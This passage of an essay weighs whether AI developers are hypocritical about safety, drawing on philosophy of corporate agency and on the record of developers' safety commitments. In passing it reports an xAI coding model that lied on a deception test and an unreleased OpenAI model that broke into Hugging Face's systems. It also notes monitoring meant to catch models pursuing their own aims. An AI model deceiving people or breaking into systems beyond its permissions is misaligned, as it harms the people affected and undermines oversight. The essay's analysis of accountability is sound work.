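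Together, the accounts of hypocrisy and of group agency give conditions for an AI developer to count as a hypocrite. Whichever accounts are combined, the words and the conduct must both belong to the company under its own procedures, and the company must meet Pettit's conditions for responsibility.

- On the pretence account, a developer is a hypocrite if it professes a commitment to safety, the people who decide about its models mostly do not share that commitment, and it intends the public to think that they do. Versions that allow self-deception drop the requirement of intent.
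- On the self-exemption account, it is a hypocrite if it blames other developers for breaking a standard, is itself to blame for breaking the same one, is not disposed to criticize itself in the same way, and has no good reason for the difference.
- On the moral seriousness account, it is a hypocrite if it makes moral claims about the danger of AI but gives those claims little or no weight when it decides what to train and release.

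A company can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A developer that condemns a rival for skipping outside tests, then skips them itself and calls this a practical necessity, exempts itself even if it sincerely believes what it says. To defend itself, it would have to identify a relevant difference, such as having a much weaker model. By contrast, a developer that says the whole industry, itself included, is moving too fast does not exempt itself by continuing. It might still be pretending to be worried, but showing this would require evidence of what its decision-makers believe and intend.

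A company's hypocrisy is also separate from that of its leaders. In *Putting Standing to Work*, Fritz and Miller (2026) consider supervisors who punish employees for breaking a rule that the supervisors also break. They may have no right to complain as individuals, but may still have that right as representatives of a company that keeps the rule. Similarly, a chief executive who warns of dangerous AI in public and laughs at the idea in private may run a company that carries out its safety policy in full.

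### Organizational hypocrisy without moral hypocrisy

A company can be hypocritical in Brunsson's sense without meeting any of these conditions. In a hypothetical case, a developer's board decides in March not to release its next model until a new safeguard is ready, which reassures the government. The company's policy staff campaign for a law that would slow the whole industry, which pleases safety advocates. In June, several large customers threaten to leave, and the board releases the model with an older safeguard. The company has responded to conflicting demands with talk, a decision and an action that do not match.

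The directors meant what they resolved in March and announced the change before the release, so the company did not pretend. It criticized no rival for doing the same and published a report criticizing its own decision, so it did not exempt itself either. The directors also took the matter seriously, spending several weeks on it and giving up some sales to strengthen the older safeguard first. We can still blame the company for breaking its resolution, or for giving in too easily, but these faults are different from hypocrisy.

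*The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* defines a hypocrite as someone who tends to communicate commitment to a norm or ideal, has a history of failing to respond to it properly, and is unjustifiably unwilling to accept blame from others for those failures. This developer accepts the blame, so it probably wouldn't be a hypocrite under this definition either. Outsiders can observe whether a company accepts blame, which makes this definition easier to apply to companies than one that depends on private feelings of guilt.

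The company is harder to excuse on Isserow and Klein's account. By campaigning for a law to slow its industry, the developer is telling other companies how to behave, and its decision in June weakens its standing to do so. Isserow and Klein add that people who have lost the standing to criticize may still be right and have good reasons for what they say. Lawmakers could therefore trust this company less and still pass the law it asked for.

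## The view that the company is not a hypocrite

People who defend an AI developer against the charge of moral hypocrisy use different arguments. Some say that no company can be a hypocrite, because companies are not moral agents. Others accept that a company can be a hypocrite, but say that this one meant what it said and was too weak-willed to act on it. Still others say that a company can consistently ask for rules that bind everyone and carry on until those rules exist. The first two arguments are inconsistent with each other, because only an agent can be weak-willed.

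### Can a company intend anything?

*Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander the Great* (Hasnas, 2012) says that philosophers have argued about corporate responsibility for decades without much agreement. Manuel Velasquez, one of the earliest skeptics, argued in 1983 that people are responsible only for acts they originate by moving their own bodies. A company has no body, so when an engineer at an AI developer starts a training run, the movement that starts it is the engineer's. Velasquez also argued that an intention has to form in the mind of the agent whose body carries it out, and a company has no such mind.

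The argument about minds matters more here, because hypocrisy depends on what a speaker believes and intends. In 1996 Peter French answered such objections by arguing that to intend something is to plan it, and that a company's decision procedures produce plans even though the company has no desires or beliefs. Velasquez responded in 2003 that real intentions belong to a single conscious mind that unites all of an agent's plans and beliefs, which no company has. On his view, a company "intends" to slow down only metaphorically. Denis Arnold defended French by arguing that a company's plans can consist of intentions its members share. David Rönnegard objected that this would work only if every member shared them, which is unlikely at any large company.

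Being able to plan may not be enough to make a company a moral agent. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* points out that a chess computer can intend to answer a move, but nobody thinks it is a moral agent. Programming a robot to follow moral rules would not make it one either, since it would not be regulating its own conduct. A skeptic could say the same about an AI developer with a safety framework. But Thomas Donaldson, who defends corporate responsibility, holds that a company is a moral agent only if it can use moral reasons in its decisions and control its own policies and rules. A developer that rewrites its framework after an internal argument about the risk to the public seems to do both, whereas the robot cannot change its program.

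Hasnas thinks the debate starts from a mistake. A company, like the White House or the New York Knicks, is a changing collection of people, and its name is shorthand for some of them. We can say that the Knicks play poor defense without supposing that the team has a mind. He also argues that companies can owe compensation, obey regulations and face public criticism without really being responsible. In his view, only criminal punishment requires such responsibility, and it can do great harm to people who did nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen survived a partner's guilty plea for obstruction of justice, but the firm's own indictment destroyed it, and more than 85,000 jobs were lost.

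On this view, critics can call an AI developer a hypocrite if they mean that some people there are hypocrites. But if the policy staff and the product staff are each sincere, as Brunsson's theory allows, then no one there is a hypocrite and the accusation is false.

That result will bother people who feel that someone must be to blame. Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, complain that defenders of corporate responsibility often start from the need to hold companies responsible and then look for a theory to justify it, and they cite Pettit's worry about unassigned responsibility as an example. The complaint is fair, because people can want a culprit when there is none. Hasnas is open to a similar complaint, though, since the harm done by punishing companies does not show that they cannot do wrong.

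### Strudler's pirates

Strudler (2023) grants in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* that groups can be agents but denies that a large company is one. His main example is Volkswagen, where managers had engineers build devices that made its diesel cars seem cleaner during emissions tests. Most Volkswagen employees did other work, such as installing windshields, cleaning floors or serving lunch, and knew nothing about the devices.

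Strudler compares ordinary employees to the crew of a ship that three pirates have captured. The pirates agree to sail south, and one of them turns the wheel while the enslaved crew scrub the deck. The pirates may form a group that turned the ship, but the crew are not part of it. Pettit answers that employees implicitly commit themselves to support what their company's spokespeople say. Strudler thinks ordinary employees make no such commitment and have no reason to. An electrician agrees to do wiring, not to stand behind decisions about engines. Even an employee who knows the company makes weapons for an oppressive government, and keeps the job only for the pay, has not authorized the sales.

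Strudler concludes that the responsible agents in a case like Volkswagen's are the leaders and the people they knowingly enlist. He argues that even if the company is its management, as one could reply, blaming the company would add nothing to blaming the managers.

An AI developer fits this picture less well than a car maker does. Many of its employees know what the next model is for and help to plan it, and some signed the 2026 statement on tools for slowing AI. On Strudler's account, a signatory who helps design a training run belongs to the group responsible for it, but one who only carries out assigned tasks does not. That group could include much of the company, though not staff such as cooks and cleaners.

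The redundancy argument is also weaker for promises that outlast the people who made them. Suppose an AI developer promises to delay any model that fails a certain test, and all its managers then leave. Most people would think the company was still bound. Strudler could say that the new managers inherit the obligation, much as an estate can owe a debt without being a moral agent. But they would not inherit their predecessors' insincerity. If the old managers never meant the promise and the new ones openly cancel it, Strudler's view implies that the hypocrites have left and the company has nothing more to answer for. A defender of corporate responsibility would say that the company made the promise in bad faith, still exists, and still owes the public an explanation.

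### Blame for something that cannot feel guilty

Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School accepts for the sake of argument that companies may be moral agents, but denies that they can deserve blame. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, she writes that blaming seems to require a target who can feel bad. Companies have no feelings, so they cannot feel guilt. They may still face penalties. In a 2021 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she suggests that the law could, for example, bar a company from public contracts to deter wrongdoing or to damage the project of the managers who deserve our anger.

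In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) reply that a company can have something that plays the same role as guilt. In their example, a chemical manufacturer called Acme learns that its new production line has polluted a river. The board investigates and concludes that Acme is responsible. The company then reprimands managers, apologizes, starts assessing the pollution in order to clean it up, and changes how it works. It does this because its policy is to make amends for harm, even at a cost, and not just to protect its image. Some employees may privately think Acme did nothing wrong, but they carry out the policy anyway.

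The obvious objection is that guilt is painful, and a company doesn't seem able to feel pain. Björnsson and Hess reply that when an organization tries to change its values, the new ones clash with its existing habits and commitments, and that this conflict is disruptive and unwelcome, much as pain is for a person. Their reply is more convincing about reform than about suffering. A victim who only wants Acme to stop polluting rivers has no reason to care whether it feels anything, but a difficult reorganization won't satisfy a victim who wants it to feel remorse.

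Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Shoemaker (2019) thinks companies can clearly be blameworthy, but that angry blame somehow fails to reach them, which leaves the public frustrated. *Zombies Incorporated* argues that companies have no experiences and so only mimic agents, but that treating them as responsible to a limited extent, partly as a bluff, can be useful because it may lead them to behave better. On that view, calling a developer a hypocrite could be worthwhile even if it were not literally true.

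Sepinwall's argument from feelings may not clear a company of hypocrisy. On the pretence account, a hypocrite makes a false show of commitment, and a company might do that without being able to feel ashamed of it. If Sepinwall is right, the company could be a hypocrite that nobody should resent. Velasquez's argument would clear the company, because a company without real intentions cannot pretend.

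### The chief executive who signs the essay and approves the training run

Suppose a chief executive says in a published essay that frontier AI development is dangerously fast, and a month later approves the company's next training run. If companies are not agents, the executive cannot explain the difference by saying that the essay was personal and the approval was the company's, because the same person did both and knew about both.

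This makes the executive easier to accuse of hypocrisy than the company, but it does not prove the accusation. An executive who exaggerated the danger to win favor with lawmakers was pretending. One who condemned rivals for a similar training run, with no good reason to treat this one differently, was claiming an unjustified exemption. One who never asked whether the essay applied to the training run failed to take the essay seriously. But the executive might also have believed the essay and approved the run reluctantly, expecting that a rival would otherwise train a comparable model with fewer precautions. Drafts, messages and the minutes of the approval meeting would help show which of these happened.

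On the sceptics' view, if one executive writes the essays and another approves the training runs, each may be consistent, so nobody is a hypocrite. This is awkward, because a company could then avoid the charge by keeping the two jobs apart, as Brunsson advises leaders to do for other reasons. Sepinwall would still blame executives for a company's wrongs, whether or not they were personally at fault, because responsibility in a hierarchy is shared. That may be a reasonable way to decide who must answer for a broken promise, but it cannot make an honest essayist a hypocrite, because hypocrisy depends on what the essayist believed and did.

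### Chairs 4 All and corporate weakness of will

Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, starts instead from the premise that companies are moral agents. He argues that they can then fail as people do, including by not doing what they have sincerely judged to be best.

Silver's invented company, Chairs 4 All, has a mission statement that puts diversity in hiring and promotion "among the highest priorities". Seven years after adopting it, the company has not improved on any measure of diversity, and an audit finds it less diverse in its hiring and promotions than 90% of firms of its size or in its sector. Biased managers may be partly to blame. But Silver thinks the company has also failed by its own standards, because it made the right judgment and did not enforce it.

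Silver compares the company to a man called Chip, who decides not to eat chocolate at a party and then eats it. Philosophers explain such lapses in different ways. Chip may have wanted the chocolate too much, cared too little about his decision, let himself reopen a question he had settled, or eaten from habit. Silver argues that a company can fail in most of these ways without consciously feeling tempted, since it can reach a judgment, form a resolution and then not act on it.

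Silver thinks habit is the most common cause. Executives adopt a new policy, but the rest of the company carries on as before. At Chairs 4 All, managers keep reading résumés and choosing candidates as they always have. They are following routines rather than rebelling. The company set up those routines earlier for its own reasons, and nobody has done enough to change them. French had expected companies to be less prone to weakness than people because they run on rules. Silver replies that a company can have rules without following them.

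An AI developer could easily fail in this way. Its leaders decide that every model must pass a new safety test before release, but nobody changes the old schedule to make room for it, so the engineers drop the test when time runs short. This is what organization theorists call policy-practice decoupling, viewed as a moral failing.

However, habit is a poor explanation for the release of a frontier model, which is a large, deliberate step that senior people know about well in advance. If a company releases a model that it had resolved to hold back, it has more likely reconsidered. Silver thinks companies are less likely than people to talk themselves out of a resolution in the moment, because they have no inner voice asking "Why shouldn't I?" But they can still talk themselves out of one through meetings and memos. A developer that loosens a safety threshold shortly before a release and publishes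 three pages of reasons may be doing much the same as Chip when he decides that a little chocolate never hurt anyone. The developer may also have good reasons, so the quality of its explanation matters.

### Telling weakness from bad faith

Outsiders often suspect that a company like Chairs 4 All never meant its statement. Silver admits that this is hard to rule out, and suggests checking whether the company usually does what it says and whether the lapse fits the strategy it has shown in practice. A lapse that is easy or convenient but clearly departs from that strategy looks like weakness, while one that serves the strategy looks more like something the company intended all along.

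One of Silver's own examples does not fit this test well. He describes a Volkswagen that wants to make cars cheaply and does not care about their effect on the environment. It resolves to meet the legal fuel efficiency standards, then cheats on the tests because that is easier than meeting the standards cheaply. Silver presents this as a failure to act on the company's judgment. But cheating served the strategy of cutting costs, and in the real case managers directed engineers to develop the devices used to cheat. By Silver's standard, that looks more like bad faith than a lapse.

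The test is also unfavorable to AI developers. Their demonstrated strategy is to train and sell models at the frontier, and releasing a model too early would serve that strategy. A developer could answer that safety has always been part of its strategy too, but then it needs a record of decisions in which it put safety first. A company that has kept several difficult promises and then breaks one under pressure can claim weakness much more credibly than one that breaks its first difficult promise.

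Silver also distinguishes weakness from accidents and from the conduct of rogue employees. One missed test could be an accident, but if a company misses tests before every release, it should have acted, especially when the stakes are high. If an employee secretly disables a safeguard, the harder this was to prevent, the less the company is to blame. Companies aren't expected to have absolute control over their staff, because that would require intrusive surveillance. Silver cites research suggesting that ethics programs that tightly control employees can make them worse at handling unfamiliar moral problems, which would be a serious drawback at a company whose technology keeps creating such problems.

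Weakness can also turn into pretence. Before the audit, the leaders of Chairs 4 All might have believed that their policy was working. If they read the results, change nothing and leave the statement on the website, they are telling job applicants something they know to be untrue. Likewise, an AI developer is pretending if it keeps advertising a test after learning that its teams are skipping it. Weakness excuses only what the developer did before it found out.

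Weakness of will does not explain every gap between talk and action, because a company can be weak-willed only about something it has itself resolved to do. A developer that says governments should slow the whole industry has not resolved to slow down by itself, so it may not have broken any resolution.

### "All of us should be bound"

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked all the leading AI companies to slow down, and Altman said only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". In those statements, neither of them said that one company should stop while the others continue. A person can believe that all the companies should be bound and still reject the claim that their own should stop alone.

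The owner of a fishing boat might want a legal limit on everyone's catch because the fish are running out, but keep fishing until there is one. This is not hypocritical if other boats would catch whatever the owner left, because the owner would lose a living by stopping without saving any fish.

An AI developer that uses this defence assumes that stopping alone would change little, because rivals would soon build similar models. It often adds that its departure would leave the most advanced AI development to less careful rivals. If both claims are true, continuing may be the best thing a worried company can do until binding rules arrive.

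The first premise is more plausible for a company in fifth place than for the leader. A leading developer's releases show rivals what is possible and give them a reason to hurry, so stopping might slow them too. The second premise cannot be true for every company that relies on it. If four companies each stay in the race because the other three are less careful, at least three of them are wrong, unless they mean different things by "careful". Each also has a financial reason to believe that its rivals are less careful. A company that has never compared its precautions with its rivals' may believe this sincerely, but it has done little to check.

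Even if both premises hold, they justify only the speed needed to keep a careful company at the frontier. The fishing boat's owner can keep fishing at the usual rate but would have trouble justifying a second boat. A developer that stays in the race for this reason can likewise justify keeping up with its rivals, but it needs a further reason to pull ahead of them. It might say that being first gives it more influence over the rules, but it would then have to show that it uses that influence to get the rules adopted.

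### Promises the defence does not cover

The defence works for statements about what everyone should do. It fails for many of the other things developers say.

| Statement | Does continuing alone fit with it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All leading developers should slow down together | Yes | It asks for joint action and does not promise to act alone |
| AI progress should be slower than it otherwise could be | Usually | It sets no pace for any one company |
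| Competitive pressure does not justify recklessness | Only if continuing is not reckless | It rules out competition as an excuse |
| We will halt if a model reaches this threshold before our safeguards are ready | Not once the condition is met | It is a promise about the company's own conduct |
| We will give outside evaluators employee-like access | Yes, if the evaluators get access | The company can keep this promise without stopping |
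| It was wrong of our rival to release an untested model | Not if the company does the same | The standard applies to the speaker too |

Altman's remark that competition does not justify recklessness is especially awkward for the defence, which appeals to competitive pressure. OpenAI can still say that its releases are not reckless, but it cannot consistently excuse a reckless release on the grounds that a rival would have made one anyway.

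A promise to halt unilaterally is the clearest exception. Its value lies in the company's commitment to halt even if its rivals do not. A developer that makes such a promise already knows that it has competitors, so their existence cannot later release it from the promise. It could have promised to halt only if other leading developers did too, but that would have earned it less praise. A company that accepts praise for an unconditional promise cannot fairly treat it as conditional later.

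A company that meant its promise can openly withdraw it without hypocrisy when circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw. People who relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it, still have a particular right to complain.

### When each audience hears something different

A company might also say that it was only trying to keep the support of several groups. Brunsson's theory explains why it would do that, but does not address whether it treated those groups fairly. Suppose a developer tells safety advocates that it is preparing to slow down and tells investors that its next model is on schedule. Both statements could be true if the preparations so far consist of one working group. But the advocates will expect a delay, the investors will not, and the developer has the support of both only because neither group knows what the other was told.

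The fault here is misleading people, which need not involve hypocrisy. A supplier who promises the same scarce part to two customers has deceived at least one of them without professing any moral standard. If the developer also led the advocates to believe, falsely, that it shared their concern, then it was a hypocrite on the pretence account. Saying that it was "only managing constituencies" would then strengthen the charge, because the developer would be admitting that it chose its words for their effect.

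A developer can deal with groups that want different things without misleading any of them. It can tell investors, employees, advocates and governments that it wants a law to slow the whole industry and will keep releasing models until there is one. It can also tell them all which risks it will not take until then. Each group would learn that it is getting less than it wants, and some would withdraw their support. One check on whether a company is being this open is whether it would be content for each group to read what it has told the others.

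Being open in this way would answer the charges of hypocrisy and deception, but a developer could still be reckless. If it warns of a grave danger and then releases the dangerous model, it may have acted consistently, but its warning would be evidence that it knew the risk.

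## Does safety talk replace action or lead to it?

A developer can be honest about its plans and still leave the public no safer. To judge whether its safety promises do any good, we need to know whether publicly committing to a safety measure makes the developer more likely to take it, other things being equal. The main views disagree about whether commitments make action more likely, less likely or neither.

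| View | Chance of the measure with a promise, compared with no promise |
|---|---|
| Reverse coupling: the promise reassures people, who stop pressing | Lower |
| Pure ceremony: the promise is only for display | The same |
| Aspirational talk: the promise gives people a standard to quote | Much the same at first, then higher |

Safety talk could lead to action on some promises and replace it on others. Reporters can easily check whether a company has published test results as promised, but a promise to halt training at some point in the future may reassure people for years before anyone can check it.

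### How outside pressure confuses the comparison

Companies that promise a measure may take it more often than companies that don't, even if the promise has no effect, because pressure from governments, customers and staff makes a company more likely to do both. Suppose 100 developers are under strong pressure and 100 under weak pressure. Under strong pressure, 80% promise a certain test and 60% run it. Under weak pressure, 20% promise it and 20% run it. If the promise makes no difference within either group, a comparison across all 200 developers will still find that 52% of those that promised the test ran it, against 28% of those that didn't.

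| Pressure | Promised the test | Of these, ran it | Did not promise | Of these, ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Weak | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Developers that promised to run the test ran it almost twice as often as those that didn't, even though the promises had no effect. The same comparison can even make harmful promises look helpful. If each promise cut a developer's chance of running the test by ten percentage points, 42% of those that promised would still run it, compared with 28% of the others.

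Researchers could avoid this mistake by comparing developers that were under similar pressure before any of them made a promise. In reverse coupling, the promise is supposed to lower later pressure, so matching companies on that later pressure would hide the effect. Companies also prefer to promise what they already intend to do, which makes promises look more effective than they are.

Laws are one such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. If OpenAI does what the document describes, the law may be the reason for both the document and the conduct.

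### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers independently scored every company and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

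The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.) The next lowest average was 34%, for offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws.

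Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Only Google and Inflection provided enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, for example by making the teams' assessments part of the process before a launch. Brunsson's theory predicts this contrast, because reporting capabilities pleases nearly everyone, while a safety team with real authority can delay or block a release.

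The security result fits the theory less well, since a developer's words and actions on security should match. But a zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good security and say little about it to avoid helping attackers. Some of the companies that scored zero also mostly do not develop models.

Wang and colleagues scored companies using only the companies' own disclosures, so much of their evidence of action is what Brunsson would call talk. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

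The study's main limitation for our purposes is that all 16 companies had made the promises. It gives a rough estimate of how often companies document a measure they have promised, but we can't estimate how often they would have taken it anyway, because the study includes no companies that refused to sign and no scores from before the signing.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. But Inflection, which signed in the first round, scored only 37%. The other six early signers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and each scored at least 67%. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being the kind of company that joins such a forum, although a company's size and money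 could explain both its membership and its score.

### Falling grades and the Seoul promises

The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

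The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Yet Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking, so a company can climb even after weakening or removing such a commitment.

The institute's views are a reason for caution about the grades, since its panel includes prominent researchers already alarmed about advanced AI. The grades also depend partly on disclosure. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, including the three that failed. Mistral objects that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add their own controls. These concerns cast little doubt on the finding about pause commitments, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

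Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They said they would publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, decide which safeguards each threshold would trigger, and follow the frameworks. Many did publish one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites an international expert report that counted 12 companies publishing or updating a framework in 2025. Those 12 may not all be Seoul signatories, so the count doesn't show how many signatories kept their promise, but it does suggest that the promise to write a framework was fairly easy to keep.

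Following the frameworks has been harder. xAI published its finished framework six months after the deadline it had set itself for meeting its Seoul promises. In it, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

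Google's case is less clear. Its framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, then added that it had run further evaluations, which confirmed the updated model was safe. If it did run them, it may have done the safety work and only failed to publish it.

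These cases show that a company can publish a precise threshold and still decide for itself, once a model is ready, whether the threshold applies. We can't use them to estimate how often companies break their promises, because Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for broken ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, sorted models by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic (2023) made an unusually clear promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet those safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

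Anthropic's policy allowed for looser rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic stressed that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

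Over the next two years, Anthropic changed many details of its policy. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), issued that month, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

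Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in February 2026. In the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up:

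- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

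Anthropic's promise to pause does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although Anthropic says this situation is likely, if not yet here. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the promise. It no longer promises to do so because, it says, if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

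When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave as reasons that its tests were ambiguous and often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some safeguards for the most dangerous models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that defending model weights against the most capable states was not currently possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

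Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

People who relied on Anthropic's earlier policy as an unconditional promise had not misread it. Anthropic now acknowledges that the policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did. The company can fairly reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy and that it announced the change openly, but reserving that right did not make the original promise conditional on what other developers did.

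Anthropic says its earlier policy led it to develop better methods for blocking dangerous requests. In May 2025, it activated the stricter safeguards for the relevant models, 20 months after first promising them, as the aspirational view would predict. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its policy worked, and customers or lawmakers might have demanded similar safeguards anyway. Still, it made this claim in an announcement that also admitted failures, and it explained specifically that making the safeguards a launch requirement gave teams a reason to build them faster.

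The same mechanism may have had a harmful side effect. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created great pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But if finding a danger forces a company to stop, its staff have a reason not to find one, so a strict promise could make a precaution less likely without reassuring anyone outside the company.

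### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The company said then that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025, it changed the rule so that it would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

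Part of the change may be in labels. A company may allow the same releases whether it rates a model after adding safeguards or rates the model's abilities first and then asks whether the safeguards are good enough. The allowance for rivals is a clearer retreat, because a competitor's carelessness can now help to justify a release.

OpenAI presented the revision of its Preparedness Framework as an improvement that added detail about how it would design safeguards and check that they worked. An internal group would review the evidence and advise the company's leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the new thresholds and safeguards are vague and that it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it did not fit the framework's criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that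 argument unconvincing.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* still includes demanding requirements. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The first of these rules became relevant in February 2026, when OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the rule's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded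 that the wording was clear.

Six months later, the company did hold back. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This stage of training rewards a model for successful results, and OpenAI's largest planned run of it was still on hold. The company also reported that it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools as soon as it made the August 7 finding. It estimated that the monitored work needed about 20% more computing power as a result.

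This is the best example in either company's record of a developer slowing down to its own disadvantage. However, OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown, and one was that another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company in that position would have tightened its controls with or without a framework. The monitoring of Astra is better evidence that the framework mattered, because OpenAI tied the monitoring to the date when it judged that Astra might be Critical.

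OpenAI then said it would revise the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that models were by then approaching or reaching thresholds mostly set in 2023. The revision could adapt the rules to dangers the company now understands better, or relax them just as they start to apply.

### Delivery, deferment or withdrawal

We can sort these changes by what happened to the earlier promise. A company delivers if it takes the promised measure, and defers if it keeps the promise but puts off acting on it. It withdraws if it removes the promise or weakens it so much that it no longer requires the conduct it once did.

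| Developer and date | Earlier promise | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test models every three months | Tests every six months | Partial withdrawal |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests in advance | Reviews its thresholds when it upgrades safeguards | Withdrawal |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Use stricter safeguards for more dangerous models | Activated them after narrowing the security standard | Delivery of a narrower promise |
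| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Withdrawal |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release nothing above "medium risk" | May release riskier models with safeguards, or after a rival does | Partial withdrawal |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Have safeguards during development of Critical models | Paused some training and added monitoring | Delivery, by its own account |

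The change Anthropic made in February 2026 is more accurately called a withdrawal than a deferment. Anthropic originally promised to act without waiting for others, and a promise to act when others do is a different promise. The company might still call the change a deferment, since it still recommends the same precautions and hopes to follow them once the whole industry does.

Clear deferment is surprisingly rare in these two histories. xAI deferred its framework and then delivered it, but Anthropic and OpenAI more often rewrote a promise than admitted that they were late in keeping it. When Anthropic was late, the delay was short. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round of tests three days after the deadline. A company that kept its policy purely for show would have little reason to count the days, although admitting such a small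 lapse does little harm.

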